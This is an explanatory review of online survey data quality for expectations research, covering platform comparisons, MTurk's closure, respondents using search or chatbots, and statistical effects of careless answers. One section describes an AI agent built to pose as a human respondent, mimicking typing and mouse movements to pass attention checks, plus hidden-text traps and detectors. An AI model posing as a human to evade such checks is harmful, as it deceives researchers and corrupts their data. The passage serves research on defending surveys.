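Cohen and colleagues cite several studies that date a jump in low-quality MTurk answers to the middle of 2018. The best-known estimates of overreaction come from Afrouzi and colleagues' 2017 baseline, before this jump. The bias hardly changed between that baseline and the comparison group in the fifth experiment. Excluding random walks, the 2017 workers responded to the latest value by about 0.3 more than they should have, and the later group by 0.33. The two figures were calculated slightly differently, but they don't suggest that the bias depended on who was in the pool in a particular year.

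Prolific's participant pool has also changed suddenly. In July 2021 a blogger recommended the site as a way to earn money, and many of her mostly young, female followers signed up. A researcher who compared inflation forecasts from before and after that month could have mistaken the newcomers' views for a change in public opinion.

### Comparing the platforms

People with a commercial stake in the result wrote several of the best-known platform comparisons. Litman co-wrote a 2019 paper that favoured Prime Panels, a CloudResearch product, over MTurk. Ekaterina Damer, a co-founder of Prolific, co-wrote a 2021 paper that found better data on Prolific than on MTurk. Douglas and colleagues took no funding from any of the platforms and reached similar conclusions about MTurk, which makes the earlier results easier to believe.

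By their standard, a high-quality respondent had to fail at most one of five attention checks, spend more than three minutes on the survey, have a unique account, internet address and location, leave a sensible comment or none, and vouch for their own data. Two of these conditions excluded the most workers on MTurk, where only 53% had a unique location and only 54% vouched for their answers. Honest neighbours can share a location, so 26% may underestimate the share of usable respondents. But about 90% of Prolific members had a unique location, and the other measures also favoured Prolific. When the survey repeated a question about green energy 21 questions later, the two answers correlated at 0.54 on MTurk and 0.87 on Prolific. Such inconsistency would be a serious problem for forecasts, because an answer that changes within minutes can't reflect a stable belief.

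Paying people according to their choices did not prevent careless answers either. In *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) had students in a laboratory, MTurk workers and Prolific members play simple games for real money. In one game, the choice that earned a player the most was also the best for everyone, so players had no good reason to choose anything else. They attributed 60% of the observations on MTurk to noise, compared with 19% on Prolific and 14% in the laboratory. An observation on Prolific cost a fifth as much as one in the laboratory, and Prolific would have been the best value if noise were the only concern.

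Later studies found that data quality on MTurk was no better. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, asked people to rate 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On MTurk, more than 96% of the pairs had a positive correlation, meaning that workers who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. In a small comparison in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 41% of 49 MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none of 50 Prolific participants.

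Online panels that give better answers tend to be less representative. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro et al., 2026) compared 13,053 respondents from nine sources. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, Prolific and CloudResearch had better data but less representative samples, Lucid had the reverse, and MTurk did badly on both. Researchers studying how people continue a series of numbers should probably choose attentive respondents. To estimate what the public expects, they may do better with a more representative panel and stricter quality checks, although these checks can make the sample less representative if some groups fail them more often.

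Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers, Not Recruitment Platforms* that good online data take considerable work in design and screening, and that MTurk looked like a bargain only to people who skipped that work. A long, dull survey with low pay will produce careless answers on any platform. CloudResearch's filters raised the share of high-quality respondents from 26% to 62% using workers from the same marketplace, which supports part of their case. But Douglas and colleagues had applied the usual minimum approval rate and experience to both the filtered and unfiltered groups, so the screening most researchers relied on was not enough.

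### Treatment effects and average levels

An unrepresentative sample can still give an accurate estimate of an experiment's effect. Coppock and colleagues examined 27 survey experiments that researchers had run on nationally representative samples and repeated on MTurk, and compared the effects within 16 groups, such as women, conservatives or people over 60. Some of the experiments tested how a message changes people's opinions on a policy.

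Of the 393 pairs of estimates, 59 (15%) differed significantly. Chance alone would produce 5%, so the effects were not identical. But the two samples never showed clear effects in opposite directions. When Coppock and colleagues plotted the original effects against those on MTurk, the slopes for the 16 groups ranged from 0.71 to 1.01, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The samples could have agreed for two reasons. Most people may respond to the experiments in about the same way, or people may respond differently for reasons unrelated to joining MTurk. If the second explanation were right, groups that responded unusually strongly in the original experiment should also have done so on MTurk. Coppock and colleagues found little sign of this, and most groups responded about as much as the average person, which favours the first explanation. But the groups were small, so the researchers could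 have missed modest differences.

According to the researchers' later corrections in *Errata on Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* (2026), their headline figure of 101,745 survey responses counts many people several times, and the analyses used 69,599 observations. None of the estimates changed. A larger concern is that all the MTurk data predate the decline in quality that began in summer 2018, since the journal received the paper that May.

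If a treatment has the same effect on everyone, a biased sample measures that effect correctly. Suppose that reading an official forecast lowers everybody's inflation forecast by one point. In the earlier example, the average would fall from 3.0% to 2.0% in the panel and from 4.2% to 3.2% in the population. The panel's estimate of the effect would be correct, although both of its averages would be 1.2 points too low. A central bank could therefore use the panel to help decide whether to publish its forecasts, but not to find out whether the public expects more than 4% inflation.

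Snowberg and Yariv's results fit this distinction. Correlations between different kinds of behaviour were similar among students, MTurk workers and the representative sample, but average levels of behaviour differed, and the MTurk workers and representative sample gave noisier answers than the students. Snowberg told the American Economic Association that the choice of sample matters to anyone who wants to know people's actual discount rates, meaning how much less they value money they will receive later.

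The effect of an accuracy incentive is less likely to carry over from one panel to another than the effect of a political message. In Drobot and colleagues' inflation survey, a few dozen extreme answers could account for the entire 3.4-point drop in the average under the bonus. If a different panel had only a fifth as many, the same bonus would lower the average by 0.7 points. The effect depends on how many respondents would answer carelessly without the bonus, and that number differs between panels. Gupta and colleagues also found that students in the laboratory responded more strongly to changes in a game's payoffs than either online group did.

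Unrepresentative samples are less of a problem for estimates of overreaction. A computer generates the latest value at random, so implied persistence is more like a treatment effect than an average level. It also differed little between demographic groups, and between MTurk workers and MIT students. But all of these samples include very few retired people or people with little schooling, so the evidence that people in general overreact is still incomplete.

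### The closure of MTurk

MTurk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). The only reason Amazon gave on the site was that it had done "an assessment". The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that Amazon had stopped accepting new customers in July, the month before it announced the closure. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser, said that MTurk had been in decline for years and that many workers had moved to competitors. CloudResearch's toolkit recruited from the same pool, so researchers can't use it to reach these workers either. CloudResearch had already begun replacing the toolkit with Connect, which has its own members.

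The closure affects researchers who had promised bonuses for forecasts, because Amazon let them award bonuses only until 30 October 2026. Someone who asked MTurk workers in early 2026 to predict inflation a year ahead can no longer pay their bonuses through the site when the figure comes out. Payment records will remain available until 28 January 2027, so researchers who may need them to document an old experiment have until then to download them.

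Researchers can still reanalyse old MTurk data and run the same tasks on other people, but they can no longer repeat an experiment on the same pool. Suppose a team repeats the 2017 baseline on Prolific and finds an implied persistence of 0.2 for a series with no persistence, where the MTurk workers had 0.45. The original estimate may have been a fluke, or Prolific members may forecast better. While MTurk was open, the team could have tested this by running both samples in the same week, although by then the pool had changed too much to recreate the conditions of 2017. A Prolific result close to 0.45 would be easier to interpret, since it would show that the bias does not depend on MTurk.

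## Do respondents look answers up or let AI answer?

An accuracy incentive pays respondents for an accurate answer, however they arrive at it. In a supervised laboratory, they have to think to earn the bonus, but at home they can search the web or ask a chatbot, which is often easier than thinking and more likely to earn the money. A bonus can therefore make answers more accurate but less informative about what people believed when they opened the survey.

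### Paying for facts that people can find

Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, tested this in a representative German survey about education. In spring 2017, 3,696 people answered online for tokens worth about 70 cents. In one question, they estimated what full-time workers earn on average without a professional qualification and with a university degree. In another, they estimated how much public schools spend per child each year. For each question, a random half of the respondents could earn about 35 cents more if their answer was "roughly correct", meaning within a fairly wide range around the true value. For school spending, the true value was €7,400, and any answer from €1,332 to €13,468 earned the bonus.

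The bonus did not improve the earnings answers, although respondents spent about 20 seconds longer on them. For school spending, it raised the share of answers within the range that earned the bonus from 37% to 50%.

The explanation seems to be that respondents googled the answers. Germany's statistical office publishes school spending, whereas the researchers had to calculate the earnings figures themselves from census data. In the bonus group, answers about school spending clustered at €6,000, €6,300, €6,500 and €6,700, which all appeared among the top results when the researchers searched for phrases from the question. One of the top results was given by 277 people in the bonus group and 50 in the other group. For earnings, 10 people in the bonus group and 3 in the other gave a top result.

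But the questions differed in other ways too. The earnings question told everyone that workers with an apprenticeship earn €1,850, so the guesses were closer together from the start and had less room to improve. To isolate the effect of searching, Grewenig and colleagues asked 4,046 new people about school spending in 2018 without offering a bonus. They told a randomly chosen group that it could, as an exception, search the internet. About 15% of that group said they had searched, compared with 1% of the others.

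Respondents may also take a bonus as a sign that the researchers care about the question, and try harder to please them. In a 2016 experiment with 3,124 people, researchers tested this by telling a random group, again without a bonus, that it was "very important" to answer as accurately as possible. The table shows how each treatment changed the answers about school spending, in percentage points except for the last row.

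| | Bonus | Permission to search | Appeal for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a top search result | +11.6 | +9.1 | −0.1 |
| Within the paid range | +13.2 | +8.7 | −1.6 |
| Within 10% of the true value | +4.4 | +5.4 | −0.1 |
| Below €100 | −6.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Extra time (seconds) | 86 | 25 | 1 |

The appeal had no visible effect, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the effect of the bonus. Allowing respondents to search produced most of that effect without a bonus.

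The exception is answers below €100, which are absurdly low for a year of schooling. The bonus cut their share from 16% to about 10%, while permission to search left it unchanged. Grewenig and colleagues note that such answers were already rarer in 2018, at 8%. Even so, a proportional fall would have been about 3 points, and a fall that large is unlikely given their estimate. The bonus therefore probably also made some people more careful.

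A rough calculation suggests that searching and the fall in absurd answers both mattered. All of the top search results lay within the paid range. If the extra people who gave one of them would otherwise have landed in the range 37% of the time, like everyone else without a bonus, searching accounts for about 7 of the 13 points. The other 6 points roughly match the fall in absurd answers.

In 2019 Grewenig and colleagues concluded that their results support asking about beliefs without a bonus. In the version published in 2022, they describe a trade-off between getting more effort and risking that respondents look up answers, which fits the evidence better. The earnings result is also a weak argument against bonuses in general, because the prize was small and 71% of unrewarded guesses about graduates' earnings were already good enough to win it.

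Searching also makes people's errors more alike, so fewer of them cancel out than when people guess for themselves. People who copy the same web page all make the same error, and the four popular figures were all too low, by 9% to 19%.

### When is looking something up a fault?

Whether searching spoils an answer depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, beliefs about school spending matter because they influence how people vote. Few voters look up the figure first, so an answer from Google doesn't measure the belief that influences their vote. Searching can also distort comparisons between groups. The bonus improved the answers of better-educated respondents more and those of older respondents less, so researchers could mistake a difference in how much groups search for a difference in what they know.

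Looking up an answer can also change what respondents believe. About two weeks later, Grewenig and colleagues asked the same people about school spending again, with no bonus for anyone. Those who had earlier been offered a bonus were still 11 percentage points more likely to answer within the range that had earned it, and they did not take reliably longer to answer, so they had apparently remembered what they found. In a survey that interviews the same people every month, a bonus could gradually make respondents better informed than the public they are supposed to represent.

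Nobody can look up next year's inflation, but respondents can look up what economists expect, and a sensible forecaster would. In September 2024, someone about to enter 10% could have found a professional forecast of about 2.1% and entered that instead. Under Drobot and colleagues' halving rule, this would have raised the bonus from about 7 cents to about $6. The change would help a researcher who wants the best possible forecast. But if this person had been bargaining on the assumption of 10% inflation, the new answer would mislead a central bank that wants to know why people are asking for higher wages.

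People research some decisions before making them. Someone choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage, for example, may well read a few forecasts before signing. If a survey is meant to predict that choice, a forecast made after a search may be more relevant. Grewenig and colleagues likewise accept that bonuses are useful for studying how people acquire information. A survey can legitimately measure either unaided beliefs or researched forecasts, but if it lets respondents decide whether to search, it will collect a mixture of the two.

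### People who ask a chatbot

Chatbots make searching even easier, since they can read the question and return a single number. Most of the evidence on their use in surveys concerns written answers. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that about a third of the Prolific members they studied in the summer of 2024 reported using AI for open-ended survey questions. This figure reflects self-reported habits rather than measured use in a particular survey.

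A higher figure comes from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reported answers evidently shaped by AI in up to 45% of submissions. One respondent had written, "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do." The version published in June 2026, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, reports more narrowly that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Many of the answers looked as if AI had written them, but some people may have copied the question to translate it or pasted in their own text. The 45% is best read as an upper limit on AI use through copying and pasting on that page.

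For the main study, the team blocked pasting and added several traps. Only 4.7% of participants then tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% included the word "hazelnut", which the team had requested in white text that software could read but people couldn't see. A few participants passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers.

A respondent who asks a chatbot what inflation will be is no longer reporting their own view, unlike one who only asks it to correct their English. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* draws a similar distinction between AI that affects only how an answer is expressed and AI that shapes the answer itself. A forecast is a single number with no wording to improve, so most of the help a chatbot can give is of the second, more damaging kind.

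### What a number hides

To detect AI use in written answers, WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends looking for near-identical phrasing across participants, remarks such as "I am not a physical entity", and long texts entered with few keystrokes. These checks don't work for numerical answers. A respondent who types "2.5" presses three keys whether the number comes from their own view of the economy, a newspaper or a chatbot.

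No published experiment appears to have measured how chatbots change the numerical forecasts in a paid survey, so the likely effect has to be inferred. Rilla and colleagues note that AI-written answers vary less than human ones and reflect the dominant patterns in the training data. A chatbot asked about inflation will probably give everyone much the same number, close to recent official forecasts.

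The unrewarded inflation forecasts in Drobot and colleagues' study averaged 6.1%, with a standard deviation of 23.8 points. If a random fifth of those respondents had instead copied 2.5% from a chatbot, the average would have fallen to 5.4% and the standard deviation to 21.3 points. The forecasts would have looked more accurate and closer together, even though nobody's own view of inflation had changed. The effect would be larger if the people who would otherwise enter the most extreme numbers were the most likely to use a chatbot.

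An accuracy incentive could have this effect if it encouraged people to use chatbots, and the result would resemble what researchers expect when respondents take more care. In the inflation experiment, people who could earn a bonus were more likely to say they had consulted a source, though most said they had not.

### Fully automated respondents

A program can also take the whole survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one using OpenAI's o4-mini model. Westwood gave it an invented age, education, income and home state. The program kept track of its earlier answers and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and for AI models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

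The program's main weakness was that it was too accurate. It named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood concedes is unrealistic for a typical respondent. But its accuracy varied with the education level it was assigned: it scored 95.5% as a person with a postgraduate degree and 30% as someone who had not finished high school. It could presumably also make less accurate inflation forecasts when playing a less educated person, so checking for unusually accurate answers would not always detect it.

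Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that passing one survey is much easier than staying on a platform that verifies identities and monitors accounts for months. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the code. Gordon adds in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that Westwood never compared the program's answers with those of real people, and that surveys pay too little to make such fraud worthwhile. Gordon works for Prolific and co-wrote the other reply, whose lead author once advised the company. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their evidence, but their main point is sound, because Westwood showed that such a program can work without showing that many people use one.

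Gordon also led the largest study of this question, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11–16% of responses on MTurk as automated, and at most about 1% on any other platform. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the AI chatbots the team tested for comparison did better than people on nearly every measure. The team concluded that most of the flagged cases were probably old-fashioned scripted bots.

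Prolific funded this study and built the detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify these results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector. The trial also provides little evidence about whether the detector can catch programs designed to evade it.

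Independent evidence gives a similar ranking of platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave their tests to 211 people in person to learn how often humans fail them. The share who failed at least one of the five best tests was 2.4% in person, 6% on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41% on MTurk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance.

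The 41% is much higher than Gordon's estimate for MTurk, probably because the two teams measured different things. Gordon's detector looks for automated software. Zhang and colleagues' most effective test examined typing and pasting, and 37% of the MTurk respondents failed it. Some of them may have been people who pasted in text from elsewhere. Because the test relies on typing and pasting, it would be much less effective in a survey that only asks for numbers.

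One AI agent escaped detection, passing the four tests it tried to evade. The expert who built it knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run in a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would make money this way. In Drobot and colleagues' forecasting survey, however, respondents could expect about $6 each, which would nearly cover the cost. The year's wait for the bonus gives some protection, because a fraudster would have to keep the account open until then.

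### Which countermeasures work?

A time limit makes searching harder. In the 2018 experiment, when respondents were allowed to search, about 14% more people did so and the average response took 25 seconds longer. If these extra searchers account for all the added time, each spent about three more minutes, so a one-minute limit would have stopped many of them. But a limit also penalises slow readers and cuts short the careful thought that the bonus is meant to encourage. It does little to prevent the use of chatbots, which can answer within seconds.

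Asking people not to use AI helps, but Rilla and colleagues cite an experiment in which up to 24% of online workers used it anyway. It is also worth asking people afterwards whether they looked anything up. When Grewenig and colleagues allowed searching, the people who said they had searched were mostly those whose answers matched a search result (correlation 0.64). People have less reason to be honest if the survey forbade searching or if they fear losing a bonus, so researchers should promise that the answer to this question won't affect their pay.

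Paste detection is better suited to text than to numbers. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* (2026) describes a tool for open-ended questions that monitors more than 15 behaviours, including pasting and switching between tabs. The company says 98.7% of the answers it flags involve AI and it wrongly flags 0.6% of honest ones. The first figure depends on how common AI use is. If only 10 of 1,000 respondents use AI and the tool catches them all, it will also flag about 6 of the other 990, so more than a third of its flags will be wrong. Tab switching could also reveal searches during a numerical question, but not if the respondent searches on a phone.

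Researchers could ask respondents to describe in writing how they arrived at their forecast, which would give the detection tools text to analyze. But a respondent could still get the number from a chatbot and write the explanation without help.

Respondents can't look up the next value of a computer-generated series, because no website lists it. Such series offer less protection against AI. The random shocks can't be predicted, but a regression on past values comes close to the best possible forecast, and a respondent could have a chatbot run one. The charts in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiments showed dots instead of numbers, which makes copying the data laborious, but some AI models can read a screenshot. If a fifth of the participants used AI to forecast a series with no persistence, and the AI always gave the correct average, implied persistence would fall from 0.45 to 0.36. The 2017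 experiment predates public chatbots, so its estimate doesn't have this problem. A team that repeated it on another panel today and found 0.36 could not tell whether the new participants were less biased or some had used AI.

For real quantities, researchers can estimate how much respondents search without identifying who did. Before the survey starts, they can list the figures that a search or a chatbot returns, then check whether rewarded respondents give these figures more often than unrewarded ones. This works well for a distinctive number such as €6,300, but less well for inflation, because 2% is both a common official forecast and a natural guess.

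The most informative approach is to copy the 2018 experiment and randomly assign respondents to receive permission to search, a bonus, or neither. If the bonus changes forecasts in ways that permission to search does not, as it did with the answers below €100, searching probably does not explain the bonus's whole effect.

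## How can careless answers look like forecast bias?

Some respondents type whatever gets them to the next page, without looking anything up or thinking about the question. Justin Sulik, a psychologist who studies online data, told the Association for Psychological Science that 5% to 10% of online data are likely to be junk, depending on the platform. Careless errors often don't cancel out, so they can shift the average forecast.

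### Averages, medians and trimming

Suppose that 90% of respondents expect 3% inflation on average and the other 10% type a random number between 0 and 100. The random answers average 50%, so the average of the whole sample is

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 50 = 7.7%

Sensible answers lie near the bottom of this range, so a random answer is far more likely to be too high than too low. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in psychiatric questionnaires in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*. Most people have few symptoms, so those who answer carelessly seem unusually ill. A range centred on the sensible answer avoids the problem. Andre and colleagues used a slider from −2% to 8%, on which random answers would average 3%.

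Researchers can also report the median, or trim the answers by removing extreme ones before averaging. The table shows the results when 10% or 30% of respondents answer at random and the others' answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers.

| Summary of the answers | 10% careless | 30% careless |
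|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| Average without the top and bottom 5% | 4.4% | 14.0% |
| Average without the top and bottom 10% | 3.4% | 11.0% |
| Average of answers within 5 interquartile ranges of the median | 3.1% | 11.7% |
| Average of answers within 1.5 interquartile ranges of the middle half | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Median | 3.3% | 4.0% |

Cutting a fixed share of answers from each end fails if the share is too small. If 10% of answers are careless, cutting 5% from the top leaves half of them in. Rules based on the interquartile range adapt to the data, but they fail when careless answers are common enough to widen the middle half. The median is the most accurate when 30% of answers are careless, though it is still a point too high.

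Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied the limit of five interquartile ranges to professional forecasts. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, applied the stricter limit to professionals' inflation forecasts, some as low as −19% or as high as 30%. Removing the outliers lowered their estimate of the noise somewhat, but most of it remained.

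Trimming can also remove sincere beliefs. If the 10% who gave high answers really expected high inflation, the public's average expectation would be 7.7%, and reporting 3.3% would hide those respondents' view. It can hide part of a finding too. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) found that when analysts revised their forecasts of company sales, their small and moderate revisions did not go far enough, but their very large ones went too far. A researcher who discarded the largest revisions as probable mistakes would have found only underreaction.

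### Copying the latest value

Careless answers can also change how strongly forecasts seem to respond to news. Suppose that participants forecast a series with no persistence and an average of zero. Four-fifths of them give the best forecast, zero, every time. The other fifth copy the latest value because it is the easiest thing to do. Implied persistence is then

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

although most people made no mistake at all. More generally, if a share *c* of people copy the latest value and everyone else forecasts perfectly, implied persistence is ρ + (1 − ρ) × *c*. This is the same formula that described people who let the latest value sway their idea of the long-run average. The 0.45 that Afrouzi and colleagues found for a series with no persistence could therefore come from everyone going 45% of the way to the latest value, or from 45% of people copying it outright.

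Estimating the slope for each person can distinguish these cases. If 45% of people copied and the rest were perfect, the average of the individual slopes would still be about 0.45, but the median would be much lower. Afrouzi and colleagues report in a footnote that the mean and median of their individual estimates give very similar results, so a careless minority can't explain their finding. The Osaka experiment supports the same conclusion, since almost every student who faced such a series overreacted.

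Answers unrelated to the series have the opposite effect. If the true persistence is 0.8 and a quarter of people place the marker at random, implied persistence falls to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which looks like underreaction. Such answers were probably rare in the 2017 baseline, because implied persistence was 0.99 for a random walk, where repeating the last value is the best strategy. If a tenth of the workers had answered at random, it should have been about 0.9.

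Workers could also have taken a shortcut by leaving each new forecast on a grey dot, which showed their forecast for the same value one round earlier. The appendix by Afrouzi and colleagues compares this screen with one that had no dot, and the dot evidently made little difference. When true persistence was 0.2, implied persistence was 0.62 with the dot and 0.63 without it. When true persistence was 0.6, implied persistence was 0.85 with the dot and 0.89 without it.

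### Forecast errors and revisions

In a survey about the real economy, researchers don't know the true persistence or what information people had, so they can't compare implied persistence with a correct value. They often look at revisions instead. In 2015 the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced a regression for average forecasts that others have since applied to individuals:

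outcome − new forecast = constant + *b* × (new forecast − old forecast)

Suppose that economists raise their forecasts of the same inflation figure from 2% to 3%, and that inflation after such revisions averages 2.6%. They went 0.4 points too far for each point of revision, so *b* is −0.4. This counts as overreaction, as in the Osaka results. If people use their information well, *b* should be zero, because otherwise they could improve a forecast by looking at their own last revision.

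This reasoning fails if people report their forecasts with some random error. Take a series with no persistence and an average of zero, and a person who knows that the best forecast is always zero. A slip of the mouse or a moment's inattention adds noise to each report, so the old forecast is *u* and the new one is *v*. These errors are independent and have the same variance, s². The regression then becomes

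outcome − *v* = constant + *b* × (*v* − *u*)

The new error, *v*, appears on both sides with opposite signs. When it happens to be high, the revision is too large and the outcome falls short of the forecast. The covariance between the two sides is −s², and the variance of the revision is 2s², so

*b* = −s² / 2s² = −0.5

Because the size of the noise cancels out, someone whose reports are off by a hundredth of a point gets the same coefficient as someone whose reports are off by ten points, and both seem to overreact strongly to news. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) similarly argues that even an arbitrarily small error in reported beliefs makes a direct test of rational forecasting reject rationality when people are rational.

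Real overreaction to the same series can also give −0.5. *b* is −0.5 whether a person forecasts each of the next two values as 0.45 times the latest one or as 0.1 times it. For a series like this, *b* doesn't distinguish a bias from noise, or a large bias from a small one.

When a series has some persistence, revisions also contain real news, which weakens the effect of the noise. The table shows the coefficient for people whose forecasts are perfect apart from independent reporting noise. The shocks to the series have a standard deviation of 20, as in the experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues, so *b* is −s² / (400ρ² + 2s²).

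| True persistence | *b* if the noise has a standard deviation of 10 | *b* if it has a standard deviation of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| 0.4 | −0.38 | −0.46 |
| 0.6 | −0.29 | −0.42 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.38 |
| 1 | −0.17 | −0.33 |

Noise alone makes people seem to overreact more to less persistent series. Bordalo and colleagues found this pattern in professional forecasts, and Afrouzi and colleagues found it when they ran the regression on data from their own experiment. The regression results are therefore weak evidence that overreaction depends on persistence.

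### Telling noise from overreaction

Afrouzi and colleagues recognise that noise alone can make *b* negative, and they rely on implied persistence for their main results. To estimate it, they regress the forecast on the latest value, which they know exactly. Noise in the forecast makes the slope less precise but doesn't push it up or down. The careful but clumsy person above would therefore have an implied persistence of zero, so random slips can't explain the 0.45 in the experiment.

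They also simulated 45 people making 40 forecasts each. Estimates of *b* became very imprecise when persistence was below 0.5, while estimates of implied persistence were precise at every level. The simulated people made no reporting errors, so the simulation shows only that implied persistence is the more precise measure. The claim that it also withstands noise depends on the algebra. Implied persistence can be used only when the series has a known form and forecasters have seen nothing but its past values.

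For professional forecasts, Bordalo and colleagues avoided using the same answer on both sides of the regression by regressing the error in the forecast for one quarter on the revision of the forecast for the following quarter. They still found strongly negative coefficients. This method removes the problem if the slips in the two forecasts are unrelated, but not if a forecaster who is carelessly high about one quarter tends to be carelessly high about the next.

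They also estimated *b* for each forecaster and took the median, which was clearly negative for 13 of their 22 series. A median protects the result from a few very careless people, but it doesn't help when everyone's answers are a little noisy, because the noise pulls every individual coefficient towards −0.5.

Juodis and Kučinskas asked how much noise would produce the negative coefficients if professional forecasters were rational. They estimated the actual noise in inflation forecasts by removing everything the forecasters' answers had in common, while allowing each forecaster to respond differently to the same news.

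| Quarters ahead | Individual *b* | Noise needed to explain it (points) | Estimated noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.36 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.34 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 3 | −0.32 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Nearly all of the estimated noise would have to be reporting error. Juodis and Kučinskas think this unlikely, since some of it must reflect erratic beliefs that forecasters really held, and they conclude that the negative coefficients are robust. That conclusion seems too strong, because elsewhere in the paper they find that a standard model of forecasting fits the data only if about half of the noise is reporting error. By their formula, that much reporting error would account for between a third and almost three-quarters of *b*, depending on the horizon. The professionals may still overreact, but probably by less than the regression suggests.

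Asking the same question twice would measure reporting error directly. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the variance of the difference between the answers is twice the variance of the error. So if the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The researcher can calculate the forecast error from one answer and the revision from the other, so that the same reporting error does not affect both. *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters* (2023) credits Manski and Molinari with using repeated answers to work out what kind of error each person makes. The method misses people who remember their first answer and repeat it, or who copy the latest value both times. Afrouzi and colleagues did not use repeated questions.

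### The cost of excluding people

Researchers often screen out careless respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. But attentive people sometimes fail them too. If a conscientious person has a 5% chance of a lapse on each of five checks, the chance of failing at least one is 23%. Allowing one failure reduces the chance of exclusion to about 2%, and would still exclude 98% of people who click at random on checks with four options.

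Strict exclusion rules can remove almost every respondent. In a 2022 paper about data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, Webb and Tangney judged that fewer than 3% of their responses came from real people. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they had counted people who didn't finish the study and assumed that anyone who failed an attention check was a bot. Sulik objects that people fail such checks at similar rates. If he is right, a researcher who applied those rules would exclude many genuine respondents and draw conclusions from a small, unusual group.

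Completion times and scores can also mislead as signs of carelessness. In the experiments on generated series, the median MTurk worker spent 5.7 minutes on the forecasts and the median MIT student 5.1 minutes, so a minimum time would have removed some of the best-trained participants. A minimum score would not have caught people who always copied the latest value, because they could expect at least 2,170 points, more than the 2,004 that the average worker in the baseline earned.

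Excluding people who fail an attention check does the most damage to an experiment when the treatment affects who passes. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to a flat fee or an accuracy bonus. Each group of 500 has 400 careful people who expect 3% inflation and 100 easily bored people who expect 6%, so the true average expectation is 3.6%. With the flat fee, all the easily bored people type random numbers between 0 and 100 and fail the check. With the bonus, half of the easily bored people answer properly and pass.

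| | Flat fee | Bonus | Apparent effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12.4% | 8.0% | −4.4 points |
| Only those who pass | 3.0% | 3.3% | +0.3 points |
| True average belief | 3.6% | 3.6% | None |

Excluding people reverses the apparent effect, even though the bonus changed nobody's belief. The exclusion undid the random assignment that had made the two groups alike, because the bonus group kept 50 people whose counterparts in the flat-fee group had been removed. The practice is common. In 2018 Jacob Montgomery, Brendan Nyhan and Michelle Torres reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that nearly half had dropped people or adjusted results using something measured after the treatment.

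Researchers can avoid this problem by putting the check before respondents learn how they will be paid. In the example, they would then exclude the same 100 people from each group and correctly find that the bonus had no effect on the beliefs of the rest. But they would also exclude the people a bonus is most likely to make more careful. A sensible compromise is to report results for everyone, using medians as well as averages, alongside results for people who passed an early check.

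### When one group takes less care than another

Two groups with identical beliefs can give different average forecasts if one has a larger share of careless respondents. Suppose that careful respondents in both groups expect 3% inflation on average, and that 5% of older people and 10% of younger people type random numbers between 0 and 100. The average forecast is then 5.4% for older people and 7.7% for younger people. A researcher might attribute the gap to the generations' different experiences of inflation, although careless answers cause all of it. If careful answers are spread as before, the medians would differ by only about 0.1 percentage points.

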